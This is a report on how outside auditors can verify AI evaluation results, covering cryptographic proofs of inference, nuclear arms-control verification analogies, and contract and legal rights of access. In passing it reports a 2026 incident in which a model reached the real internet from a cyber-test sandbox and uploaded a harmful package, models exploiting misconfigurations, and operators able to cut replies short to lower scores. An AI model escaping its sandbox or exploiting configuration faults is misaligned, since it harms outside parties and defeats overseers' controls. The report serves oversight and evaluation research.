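A proof of inference removes the need to trust a chip. Inference means running a model to get an answer. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, and later attaches to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as

y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the answer, F is the model's calculation, W is the committed weights and x is the prompt. The seed r fixes the random choices that the model makes when picking words. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights. Cheaper methods exist, such as the fingerprints of a model's intermediate calculations that Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, propose, but the person checking those fingerprints needs a copy of the model.

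A proof is useful only if checking it takes much less computation than repeating the calculation. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, and Freivalds' algorithm can check a multiplication without repeating it. To test a developer's claim that A × B = C, the checker picks a random column of numbers v and compares A(Bv) with Cv. For example, suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The developer claims that C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), but the last number should be 50. With v = (2, 3), the checker gets A(Bv) = (104, 236) and Cv = (104, 239), so the claim is false.

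For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes 125 billion multiplications, whereas this check takes 75 million. A false answer can pass by luck, but Solberg's system does the arithmetic with remainders modulo a prime number of about two billion, so the chance is at most one in two billion. The developer must not know v before committing to C, or it could choose errors that cancel out.

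Proof systems for language models use more elaborate versions of these checks on numbers that the developer has committed to but the checker never sees in full. They usually produce the random numbers by hashing the developer's existing commitments, so the developer cannot choose them freely. This also lets anyone check the proof later without contacting the developer.

These systems also need exact arithmetic, but ordinary inference rounds its numbers, and the results can vary slightly with the software and with how many requests the server handles together. The developer therefore has to prove the output of a modified model that uses only whole numbers.

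### From hours to seconds

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied such proofs directly to evaluation. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. They generated proofs of a model's outputs on a public set of test questions and packaged the proofs into a certificate that a model with fixed, private weights had achieved a stated score. This is close to what an auditor wants, but it took too much computation to be practical for large models. As late as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

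Generating these proofs has since become much faster. On 2 November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype that Anthropic built with researchers at several other institutions. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that uses about 17 billion of its roughly 400 billion parameters for each token. On one Nvidia H100 GPU, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), so 1,000 tokens would take about nine seconds on average. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), which cites Anthropic's report.

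Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Proving still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing, according to Anthropic's measurements.

Solberg's system, Sable, also appeared in November. It works on smaller models but proves more about each reply.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, about 32 billion each |
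| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or about 44 per second (Qwen2.5-32B) |
| Cost relative to running the model | 72 to 94 times, compared with a standard fast system | 41 to 50 times, compared with Sable's own whole-number system |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
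| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Weights stay hidden | Yes | No |
| Part of the reply covered | One token by default, with a looser check of every token as an option | Every token, the random choices and the point where the reply ends |

The speeds are not directly comparable because the models and GPUs differ. The descriptions of what each system covers come partly from Solberg, who has an interest in the comparison, although both teams have published their code. Attestable, a company that has not published its code, reported 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* pointed out that, as of 12 August, nobody outside the company could rerun its benchmarks.

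Sable's proofs gradually reveal the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a private model, so he recommends the current version only for models whose weights are public. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture. Anthropic also warns that the time it takes to produce a proof might leak information about the weights.

FlashProve also requires some trust in its software. Its developers proved the security of the mathematical protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof. But the developers do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match. An auditor could use the fast verifier for most proofs and recheck a sample with the slow one. A mistake in the prover matters less to the auditor, because a sound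 verifier would reject a false proof however the prover produced it.

### How much of an evaluation anyone can prove today

Proving a model's answers to a multiple-choice test is already practical. If a test has 1,000 questions that each fit within 1,024 tokens, FlashProve could prove all the answers in about 2.6 hours on one H100. It checks a single token by default, which would be enough if each answer is one letter.

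Long cyber evaluations are far beyond what FlashProve can prove. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated network. At 110 tokens per second, one GPU would need about ten and a half days to prove one attempt, even if FlashProve could handle texts that long. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, Sable would cost about $1,600 per attempt, for a much smaller model. That is small compared with the $300,000 or more that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a basic audit, but each attempt would need about 24,000 proofs, more than Solberg considers safe for private weights.

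These figures also treat the attempt as thousands of separate short texts, but each step depends on the earlier ones. Sable took 253 seconds to prove four separate texts of 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds to prove a single text of the same total length. The extra time would grow with longer texts, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones still available to it.

The modified arithmetic also means that the proven model is not quite the one customers use. FlashProve's most likely next token differed from the ordinary model's at 6.8% of positions in one collection of texts and 9.4% in another. If the differences are independent, even the lower rate leaves less than a 0.1% chance of complete agreement over 100 tokens (0.932¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009). Consistent with this estimate, Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of the 192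 ordinary replies Anthropic's researchers compared with the whole-number model matched it throughout. A company therefore cannot run its usual system and expect to prove the exact output afterwards.

An evaluator can avoid this by running the whole test on the modified model, but must then show that the result also applies to the ordinary one. Solberg found that the modified and ordinary versions of his Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of each other on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But a long attack involves many more steps than a school mathematics problem, so small differences could accumulate.

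In the preprint *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026), an independent researcher, tries to prove the ordinary calculation instead. The operator commits to a record of the run, and the proof covers randomly chosen parts of it, with an allowance for rounding. The sample must be large because a dishonest operator could prepare one false proof after another until one passed. If half the work is wrong, 105 samples all miss the errors with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so an operator that tried 2⁶⁴ times would have only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of success.

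By default, however, Song's method guarantees detection only when at least half of the work is wrong. An operator could substitute just under half of the words in every reply and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% raises the total number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much computation. Song has proved replies from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which took 450 seconds of GPU time, but the method has not yet been shown to work on a model anywhere near the size of Llama 4 Maverick. The commitment covers hidden instructions and number formats as well as the weights, so an operator could not secretly add an instruction that made the model refuse dangerous tasks.

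### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof that a model gave certain answers does not show that the questions were good. A proven score on SWE-bench Pro, for example, would still depend on the benchmark's broken tasks. Public questions, like those South and colleagues used, let readers judge the test, but a developer may have trained its model on them. Private questions avoid this problem, but readers have to trust whoever wrote them.

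The proof also has to cover the whole reply. In a test for dangerous capabilities, an operator could lower the score by cutting replies short before the model reached the answer. Solberg points out that FlashProve would accept such a reply as a valid shorter one, whereas Sable also proves that the reply ended where it should have under the model's rules. If the scoring rule is simple, the auditor can recalculate the score from the proven answers. Otherwise the scorer needs its own proof or attestation.

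An operator can still withhold proven runs that it dislikes. If it chooses the seeds, it can generate ten replies to the same question and publish the proof of one. An auditor could prevent this with Sable's method, which derives the seed from a random number that the client supplies. If the auditor supplies ten seeds, each question has exactly ten correct replies, and the operator must provide a proof of each. The operator might claim that some proofs failed for technical reasons, but Song's target is for an honest service to fail no more than about once in a million replies. By that standard, even two or three failures in a small test would be suspicious.

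Seeds are much less effective when the model works in a sandbox. The model issues a command, the harness runs it, and the output becomes part of the next prompt. If a machine in the sandbox responds slightly differently on a rerun, the model may act differently even with the same seed. An operator could therefore restart a run until it produced the result the operator wanted, and every step of the published run would still have a valid proof.

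The same gap explains why a proof of inference would not have revealed the open internet connection in 2026. A proof can show that the committed model produced a certain command after receiving a certain response. It cannot show whether that response came from Irregular's simulated company or a real one. Song explicitly says that his method does not guarantee that tool outputs are true. Every token Mythos 5 generated when it uploaded its harmful package to a public registry could have had a valid proof.

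Cryptographic and hardware proofs would have given an auditor more confidence that the transcripts were authentic, but someone would still have had to search the transcripts for the evidence they contained of the connection.

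## Arms inspection with equipment that neither side trusts

Suppose one country agrees to dismantle ten nuclear warheads and invites another to confirm that it has. The inspectors have to check that each sealed container holds a warhead without learning the warhead's secret design. Revealing the design would breach both countries' obligations under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. A radiation detector could identify the material inside, but a good one would also reveal details of the design.

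The country that owns the warheads, called the host, fears that the detector will leak its secrets. The inspector fears that the host has altered the detector to give the answer the host wants. An AI developer that refuses to open its systems shares the host's worry about leaks, and an auditor who depends on a score from those systems shares the inspector's worry about tampering.

### Certification and authentication

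*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines two tasks, one for each side. Certification is the process by which the host gains confidence that an instrument is safe to use near weapons and does not store or transmit secrets. Authentication is the process by which the inspector gains confidence that the instrument works as expected and that nobody has tampered with it.

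The two tasks conflict because each side wants to be the last to examine the instrument. Certification gives the host an ideal opportunity to tamper with it. Under New START, a treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it to the host country 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle the equipment during an eight-hour examination with the inspector present. The host also stored it between uses.

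This was tolerable because the instruments were simple neutron counters, which inspectors used mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. The inspectors checked that the counters responded to a known radioactive source but did little to test the software. Vavrek and colleagues expect that measuring warheads directly would require much stricter authentication.

### A barrier that shows only a light

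An information barrier lets an instrument take a sensitive measurement but shows the inspector only whether the result passed. In 2007 Norway and the United Kingdom began to build one together through the UK-Norway Initiative. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes two prototypes, one made in each country from a joint design. A detector measures gamma rays from a closed container, and software compares them with the declared material. A green light means the material is present, and a red light means it is absent or there is too little of it. The device then deletes the data.

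The inspector still needs a reason to trust the light's signal. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) points out that a barrier moves the problem from the warhead to the barrier. To address this, Norway and the United Kingdom used standard parts in replaceable modules. The inspector could ask the host to swap any module and then check the removed one for alterations.

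MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose that neither side may include a "black box", a part the other does not fully understand, in the instrument. They also recommend that the instrument do as little as possible and that its documentation be complete enough for an independent party to build a copy. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes a design in which the host supplies the hardware for the part that handles secrets and the inspector supplies its programming.

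By 2015, the UK-Norway barrier could confirm in a laboratory that weapons-grade plutonium was present. The partners had written its software in two programming languages to learn which version was easier to authenticate. They still called it a research tool and expected difficulties using it in a real inspection.

### Choosing one unit from ten

An inspector who cannot take apart the instrument that measures the warhead can take apart others like it. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron suggest that the two sides design the instrument together and the host then certifies several copies. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes at least one more home to dismantle.

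Suppose there are ten copies. If the host has altered all of them, dismantling any one exposes the fraud, provided the inspector recognises the alteration. If the host has altered only one, the inspector has a 10% chance of picking it for the measurement. If the inspector also dismantles three others, there is a 30% chance of finding the altered copy that way and a 60% chance that it is among the six spares.

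More generally, if the host alters *a* of the ten units and the inspector dismantles *k*, the chance that the inspector uses an altered unit and finds no alteration is

P = (a/10) × C(10 − a, k) ÷ C(9, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from n.

| Units the host altered | Inspector dismantles 1 | Inspector dismantles 3 | Inspector dismantles 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
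| 2 | 18% | 13% | 0% |
| 5 | 28% | 6% | 0% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A cheating host would therefore alter five units if it expected the inspector to dismantle one, but only two if it expected the inspector to dismantle three. Even if the inspector dismantles all nine unused units, a host that altered one unit has a 10% chance of success. Reducing that chance requires more copies or repeated measurements with freshly chosen units.

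Random selection can also protect the host. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), the inspector supplies the copies and the host may take apart all but two, which both sides then use interchangeably.

The calculation assumes that nobody alters a unit after selection. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, in *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool*, warn that the method only "changes the problem". The inspector gains time and a private laboratory, but must keep track of both the dismantled unit and the one in use. The unit in use may be a large machine deep inside the host's territory.

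The calculation also assumes that the inspector can recognise an alteration. Vavrek and colleagues tampered with their own detector by replacing functions in a software library it used. The detector's main code stayed the same, so hashing it would not have revealed the tampering. In one attack, the altered library duplicated 10% of the detected gamma rays, but only during the hours when an inspection was expected. A host could then remove 10% of a warhead's gamma-emitting material without changing the reading.

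To catch such tampering, the researchers run the instrument with a secret sequence of random settings before the host receives it, then repeat the sequence afterwards and compare the results. The settings can include the clock, so the test may expose an alteration that takes effect only on a particular date. The method detected both kinds of tampering they tried, but they still call authentication an open problem in arms control.

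### Confidence in the UK-Norway exercises

In June 2009 the UK-Norway Initiative rehearsed the dismantling of a fictional bomb, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain the inspector. The inspectors maintained a chain of custody, an unbroken record of where the bomb and its parts were. They checked rooms for hidden radioactive material and put seals on doors and containers. They made each seal unique with glitter in glue, photographed the random pattern and later compared it with a new photograph. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly.

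The information barrier confirmed the material in all four uses, and the inspectors reported high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the dismantling process. But the host had supplied all the equipment used inside the facility, and nobody authenticated it during the exercise. Both governments acknowledged "obvious weaknesses" in the technology and procedures. The measurements also could not establish that the object was the declared weapon rather than something else containing the same material, a difficulty specialists call the initialization problem.

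The countries swapped roles in December 2010, at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. This time the organisers told the host to put security first and to respond to requests rather than offer help. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the host withheld plans of the building and would not discuss how the weapon containers were made. The inspectors could not judge whether the seals and detector would work on those containers or whether the host could fool the measurement, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy.

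The host's cooperation probably explains much of the difference in the inspectors' confidence, since they had not authenticated the equipment in 2009 either. The two governments later adopted a distinction from King's College London between trust, a belief about the other side's motives, and confidence, a judgement based on evidence. They warned that inspectors who become familiar with a host may confuse the two. An auditor who works for weeks beside helpful staff at an AI company could make the same mistake.

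The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes a separate American and British exercise, in 2010 and 2011, in which participants' confidence proved easy to disrupt.

### Comparing warheads without recording their design

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way to avoid recording the secret at all. The inspector compares a warhead with a reference warhead already believed to be genuine, such as one from a missile the inspector chose. A neutron beam passes through each object onto detectors that the host has secretly preloaded with counts.

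Suppose the two sides agree on a total of 1,000 counts, the number a detector would record with nothing in the way. If a detector would record only 400 through the reference warhead, the host preloads it with 600. An identical warhead brings the total to 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about its design. A fake that lets 550 through brings the total to 1,150, and the excess of 150 is far larger than the usual random variation of about 32 (√1,000).

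The host might try to hide the fake by preloading 450. To prevent this, the host must prepare one set of detectors per object, and the inspector randomly assigns the sets to the objects. With one reference and one fake, the altered set has a 50% chance of being assigned to the reference, where it gives the wrong total. The host's chance of escaping detection for five rounds is about 3% (0.5⁵).

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the idea on hidden arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. Their detectors were tubes of gel in which neutrons produce visible bubbles, so there were no electronics to alter or bug. An arrangement identical to the reference gave results consistent with chance (p = 0.47). Three altered arrangements were easy to detect (p < 10⁻¹⁵). The fourth, in which an aluminium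 cube replaced a steel one, was harder to detect (p = 0.013), and the researchers suggested a stricter criterion or repeated tests for such cases.

They also calculated the odds for ten objects. A host could present nine fakes with matching preloads beside the one genuine reference. If the test misses a mismatch 10% of the time, the host escapes detection in one round with probability 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19. Repeating the test lowers this probability.

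The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it tested the principle rather than a working system. The method also has the initialization problem, because a false reference would make matching fakes look genuine.

### Proposals for AI agreements between states

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) argued that, with substantial preparation, verifying compliance with an AI treaty need be no harder than the verification already achieved in nuclear arms control. The preparations he listed included a secure and affordable way to check AI hardware without exposing private information.

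The simplest proposals copy nuclear inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) discusses visits to declared data centres to check compliance with limits on computing power. It draws on New START, whose small number of highly structured inspections counted hardware, and on the seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency puts on nuclear materials. However, counting chips does not show what computations they are running.

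*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes several ways to check whether AI chips are doing the declared work. These include security features within the chips, jointly vetted devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use. Inspectors could then compare the measurements with what was declared. Some checks would need a small computing cluster that both sides can physically secure, where they could rerun part of the work.

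*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that such a mutually trusted data centre is one to six years away. Because both sides will probably find it difficult to trust existing chips, it suggests limiting how much information can leave the building and using on-site staff who have little outside contact.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design meant to work without a processor that both sides trust. A gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspector, while the host kept the original data. An optical splitter would give the host a copy of everything the inspector receives, so the host could confirm that no secrets were leaving but could not interfere with the inspector's signal.

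Later, the inspector picks hashes at random, and the host must supply the matching data to a secure facility that checks it without showing it to the inspector. If the host has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 challenges have a 96% chance of catching at least one. The design assumes that somebody is watching the site for hidden cables and transmitters, and it does not solve the problem of repeating the AI calculations exactly. It stops the results of secret work from leaving the data centre, but does not directly stop the work itself.

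Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They expect that a state could probably circumvent both the chip-based checks and the external devices until there is substantial progress on problems such as tamper-proof server enclosures. They consider interviews and whistleblower programmes closer to ready, but are unsure how well these would work because staff may be loyal or good at lying.

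### Where the comparison fails

A seal is much weaker evidence about a test environment than about a warhead. A sealed warhead stays the same until someone opens the container, but a sealed server can receive new software over its network connection while the seal remains intact. Evaluation partners also change their set-ups for legitimate reasons.

The rule against black boxes is also much harder to follow for AI evaluations. Two governments can design a single-purpose detector, but an AI evaluation runs on commercial chips and large amounts of software that neither the developer nor the auditor fully understands.

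Arms inspectors also have more bargaining power than AI auditors. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron argue that a host has reason to behave well because it will soon inspect the other country, and that either side can veto the instrument. An AI developer never inspects its auditor, and an auditor who rejects the equipment may lose the job.

A jointly designed program could use a single yes-or-no light to report whether any machine in a sandbox had reached the internet, without revealing how the partner built the network. The light would be a poor way to report a capability score, because the auditor needs the transcripts to see whether the model cheated or the harness failed.

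Random selection may work better for AI evaluations than for warheads, because software is easy to copy. A partner could create ten copies of a test environment from one template and let the auditor choose which to use and which to take apart. Taking a copy apart could reveal a mistake in the template but not in a firewall outside the copies, so the auditor would still have to test the connection from a copy running on the partner's own network.

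## Rights of access in contracts and law

An auditor can inspect an AI company's evaluation infrastructure only if a contract or a law gives it that right, or if the company agrees at the time. To help with a fault like the one at Irregular, a right of access must cover the evaluation infrastructure as well as the model, extend to evaluation partners, and carry some consequence for refusal.

### How a right can reach a partner's machines

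A contract normally binds only the parties that sign it. If an auditor has a contract with the developer, and the developer has a separate one with the partner, the partner has no contractual duty to the auditor. The developer can change this by including a flow-down clause in its contract with the partner, requiring the partner to admit the developer's auditor. Without that clause, the partner can lawfully refuse, and the developer can only try to persuade it or hire a different partner.

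Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, an EU bank's contract with a technology supplier that supports a critical function must give the bank, anyone it appoints and its regulator the right to inspect and audit the supplier. If an inspection would affect the rights of the supplier's other clients, the bank and the supplier can agree on another form of assurance. An evaluation partner that works for competing AI developers would probably need the same exception.

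### What Anthropic now asks of its testing partners

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) lists practices for every organisation that tests the company's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The list applies in full when a partner runs cyber evaluations with its own harness, sandbox or agents. Anthropic admitted that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

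By default, the sandbox's only outside connection should be to the model's API, and the partner should verify this before every evaluation. The partner should also have the model look for weaknesses in the configuration and then try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. The partner should then confirm that each task is solvable, because a model given an impossible task often looks for other ways to complete it.

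The prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. Anthropic wants partners to write the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a factual claim like the one in the 2026 prompts becomes false if someone misconfigures the network. During the run, a monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and alert a human and end the exercise if the model goes out of scope.

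Each step could leave evidence for an outside auditor, if the partner keeps the right record.

| Step | Record the partner could keep | What an outside auditor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the sandbox | Time-stamped connection attempts from every machine | Confirm that the partner did the test and that every attempt failed |
| Have the model try to escape | The transcript and the configuration it attacked | Judge whether the model made a serious attempt |
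| Confirm that the task is solvable | A log of a known solution running in the same environment | Run the solution again |
| State the scope | The full prompt | Compare it with the firewall rules and the list of targets |
| Monitor the run | The monitor's rules, its alerts and the time each run ended | Plant a violation and see whether the monitor stops the run |

The first record would have been the most useful in 2026. The escape attempt is weaker evidence, because a model that fails to escape may have missed a route that another model would find. The record of a known solution is directly relevant to the score, because it shows that the task can be solved.

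Under the published practices, partners are supposed to do this work, but they are not required to keep the results or show them to anyone outside. The practices also give no auditor a right to visit and set no penalty for skipping a step. Anthropic can still impose a strong sanction by withholding its models. It paused external cyber evaluations after the incidents and resumed them only with the practices in place. An outside auditor benefits from that pressure only if Anthropic collects the records and passes them on.

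Some evaluations may still need internet access, and for those Anthropic will work with the evaluator to find out whether they can reliably detect and halt runs that go out of scope. An auditor should ask for a list of these exceptions and could then treat an open connection on any unlisted test as a fault.

Anthropic says it also follows the practices. When it searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, it found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox to reach outside systems. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Anyone who relies on Anthropic's own scores should ask which evaluations were affected and whether any results changed.

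### A record of the configuration behind each run

A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, proposes that an evaluator give its client a dated record of every run. The record would include the version of the environment or harness, the network policy in effect, the list of targets, the settings of the model and its safeguards, and an identifier for the stored evidence. It would also show whether the client shared the environment with others.

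If a partner learns in July that version 14 of its network policy has left a connection open since January, it can use these records to search for version 14 and list the affected runs for each client. Without them, its engineers would have to reconstruct the list from old logs, some of which may no longer exist.

The commentary proposes adding two rights to the contract. First, the partner would have to notify a client of any serious fault in infrastructure that the client's runs had used, even if the fault was found during another client's test. Ordinary incident clauses cover only the client's own project. The notice would identify the affected runs and dates, the control that failed, any outside network activity, and the evidence the partner had not yet accounted for. Second, the client could ask the partner to check all of the client's past runs against the faulty configuration and report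 the result.

These rights would have helped the developers in 2026, who depended on one another's discoveries and on Irregular's decision to contact them. A contract should also set a deadline for the notice, because other clients may still be running tests in the faulty environment. A partner can meet these terms with much less effort than an inspection would take, and without revealing anything confidential about its other clients.

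The record has to come from the live settings, because a copy of Irregular's design would have shown a closed network. The partner writes the record and could alter it later unless it sends the client a copy or a cryptographic commitment when the run starts. The rights in the proposal belong to the client, so an auditor or regulator would have to get the answers through the client. The client's contract with the auditor should therefore require the client to request the answers and hand them over.

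### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside a developer's offices or systems for an extended period. Anthropic promised such access in September 2026, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged on 12 September that his company would provide it too.

METR published its own proposals for such work on 14 October. It wants developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. For experiments on unreleased models, METR says outside researchers would "ideally have codebase and infrastructure access" comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones reports that this access would include training code and the company's simulation tools.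 This is the most direct request for infrastructure access in the terms that evaluators and developers have published, but it concerns the developer's own systems.

The next day, Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, saying it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. NDTV reports that the METR team's access is roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing what they cover.

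Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

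An evaluator with an employee's access can see only what an employee can see. In June 2026, a METR team with full access to Anthropic's systems might have found the incidents in the transcripts, but it could have tested the network only if Anthropic's staff had the right to do so. Employee-like access makes the developer's contract with its partner more important, because that contract limits what both the developer's staff and the evaluator can inspect.

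### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

In September OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. The principles include allowing time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Access should also be proportionate and respect legal, security and intellectual property limits, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*. A short delay before publication is reasonable for a fault in a test network, since announcing it early could help an attacker find it. The delay would be harmful if it also held up a warning to other developers that use the same network.

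The first agreements followed on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI says it will provide source code, evaluation data, monitoring systems and discussions with engineers, depending on the assessment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An assessor with a harness's source code could look for many of the faults that distort scores, such as a token limit that ends runs too early.

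These terms are weaker than Altman's pledge. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio. This limits an infrastructure auditor, because engineers are likely to mention a crashed machine or a temporary firewall change in a message long before anyone writes a report about it. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

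Transluce's agreement with OpenAI sets out in unusual detail what happens when OpenAI refuses access. Transluce's staff will start work in early December and can request more access during the audit, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

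Under a similar arrangement, Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Under both agreements, the public can learn of a refusal, but neither agreement requires the evaluator to withhold its opinion, as accounting rules would if the missing evidence were important enough.

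Older contracts can be much more restrictive. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If such a clause covered the name of a testing partner, an evaluator who found an open network at one developer could not warn other developers. To allow that warning, the contract would need an exception for faults in shared infrastructure.

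### Standards that evaluators have written

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum working conditions for outside evaluators. Transluce will use it to document its working conditions at OpenAI. A common format would let readers compare evaluators' access, but comparing their access to infrastructure would depend on whether each evaluator reported who owned and configured the machines.

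Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. This suits infrastructure well, because a single successful connection or one line in a network log could disprove a claim such as "no machine in last week's cyber tests could reach a public address."

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate disputes. Continuous assessment would suit evaluation infrastructure because settings can change between runs. The paper recommends that assessments cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, those agents' security controls and permissions, and the alignment of the models. A developer could cover all three without letting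 anyone examine an outside testing partner's network.

To limit conflicts of interest, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work as evaluator.

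A developer that dislikes an evaluator's standard can choose a different evaluator. A law could prevent this by giving every qualified auditor the same minimum rights.

### The White House accord and the law

In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The steps are voluntary, so an auditor who is refused access has no legal remedy under the accord. The accord has still had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing the November assessments. The commentator thezvi noted that the announcement did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

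EU law gives an enforceable right of access to a public authority, the European Commission. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the documents it has received are not enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A company that fails to provide access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began to apply on 2 August 2026.

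Article 92 lets the Commission demand access to a model from the company that provides it. Article 91 lets it demand documents and further information from that company, which could include the company's records of a partner's tests. Neither article expressly allows the Commission to inspect an evaluation partner's network. The Commission could instead run its own tests on its own machines, but these would not show whether the earlier scores were sound.

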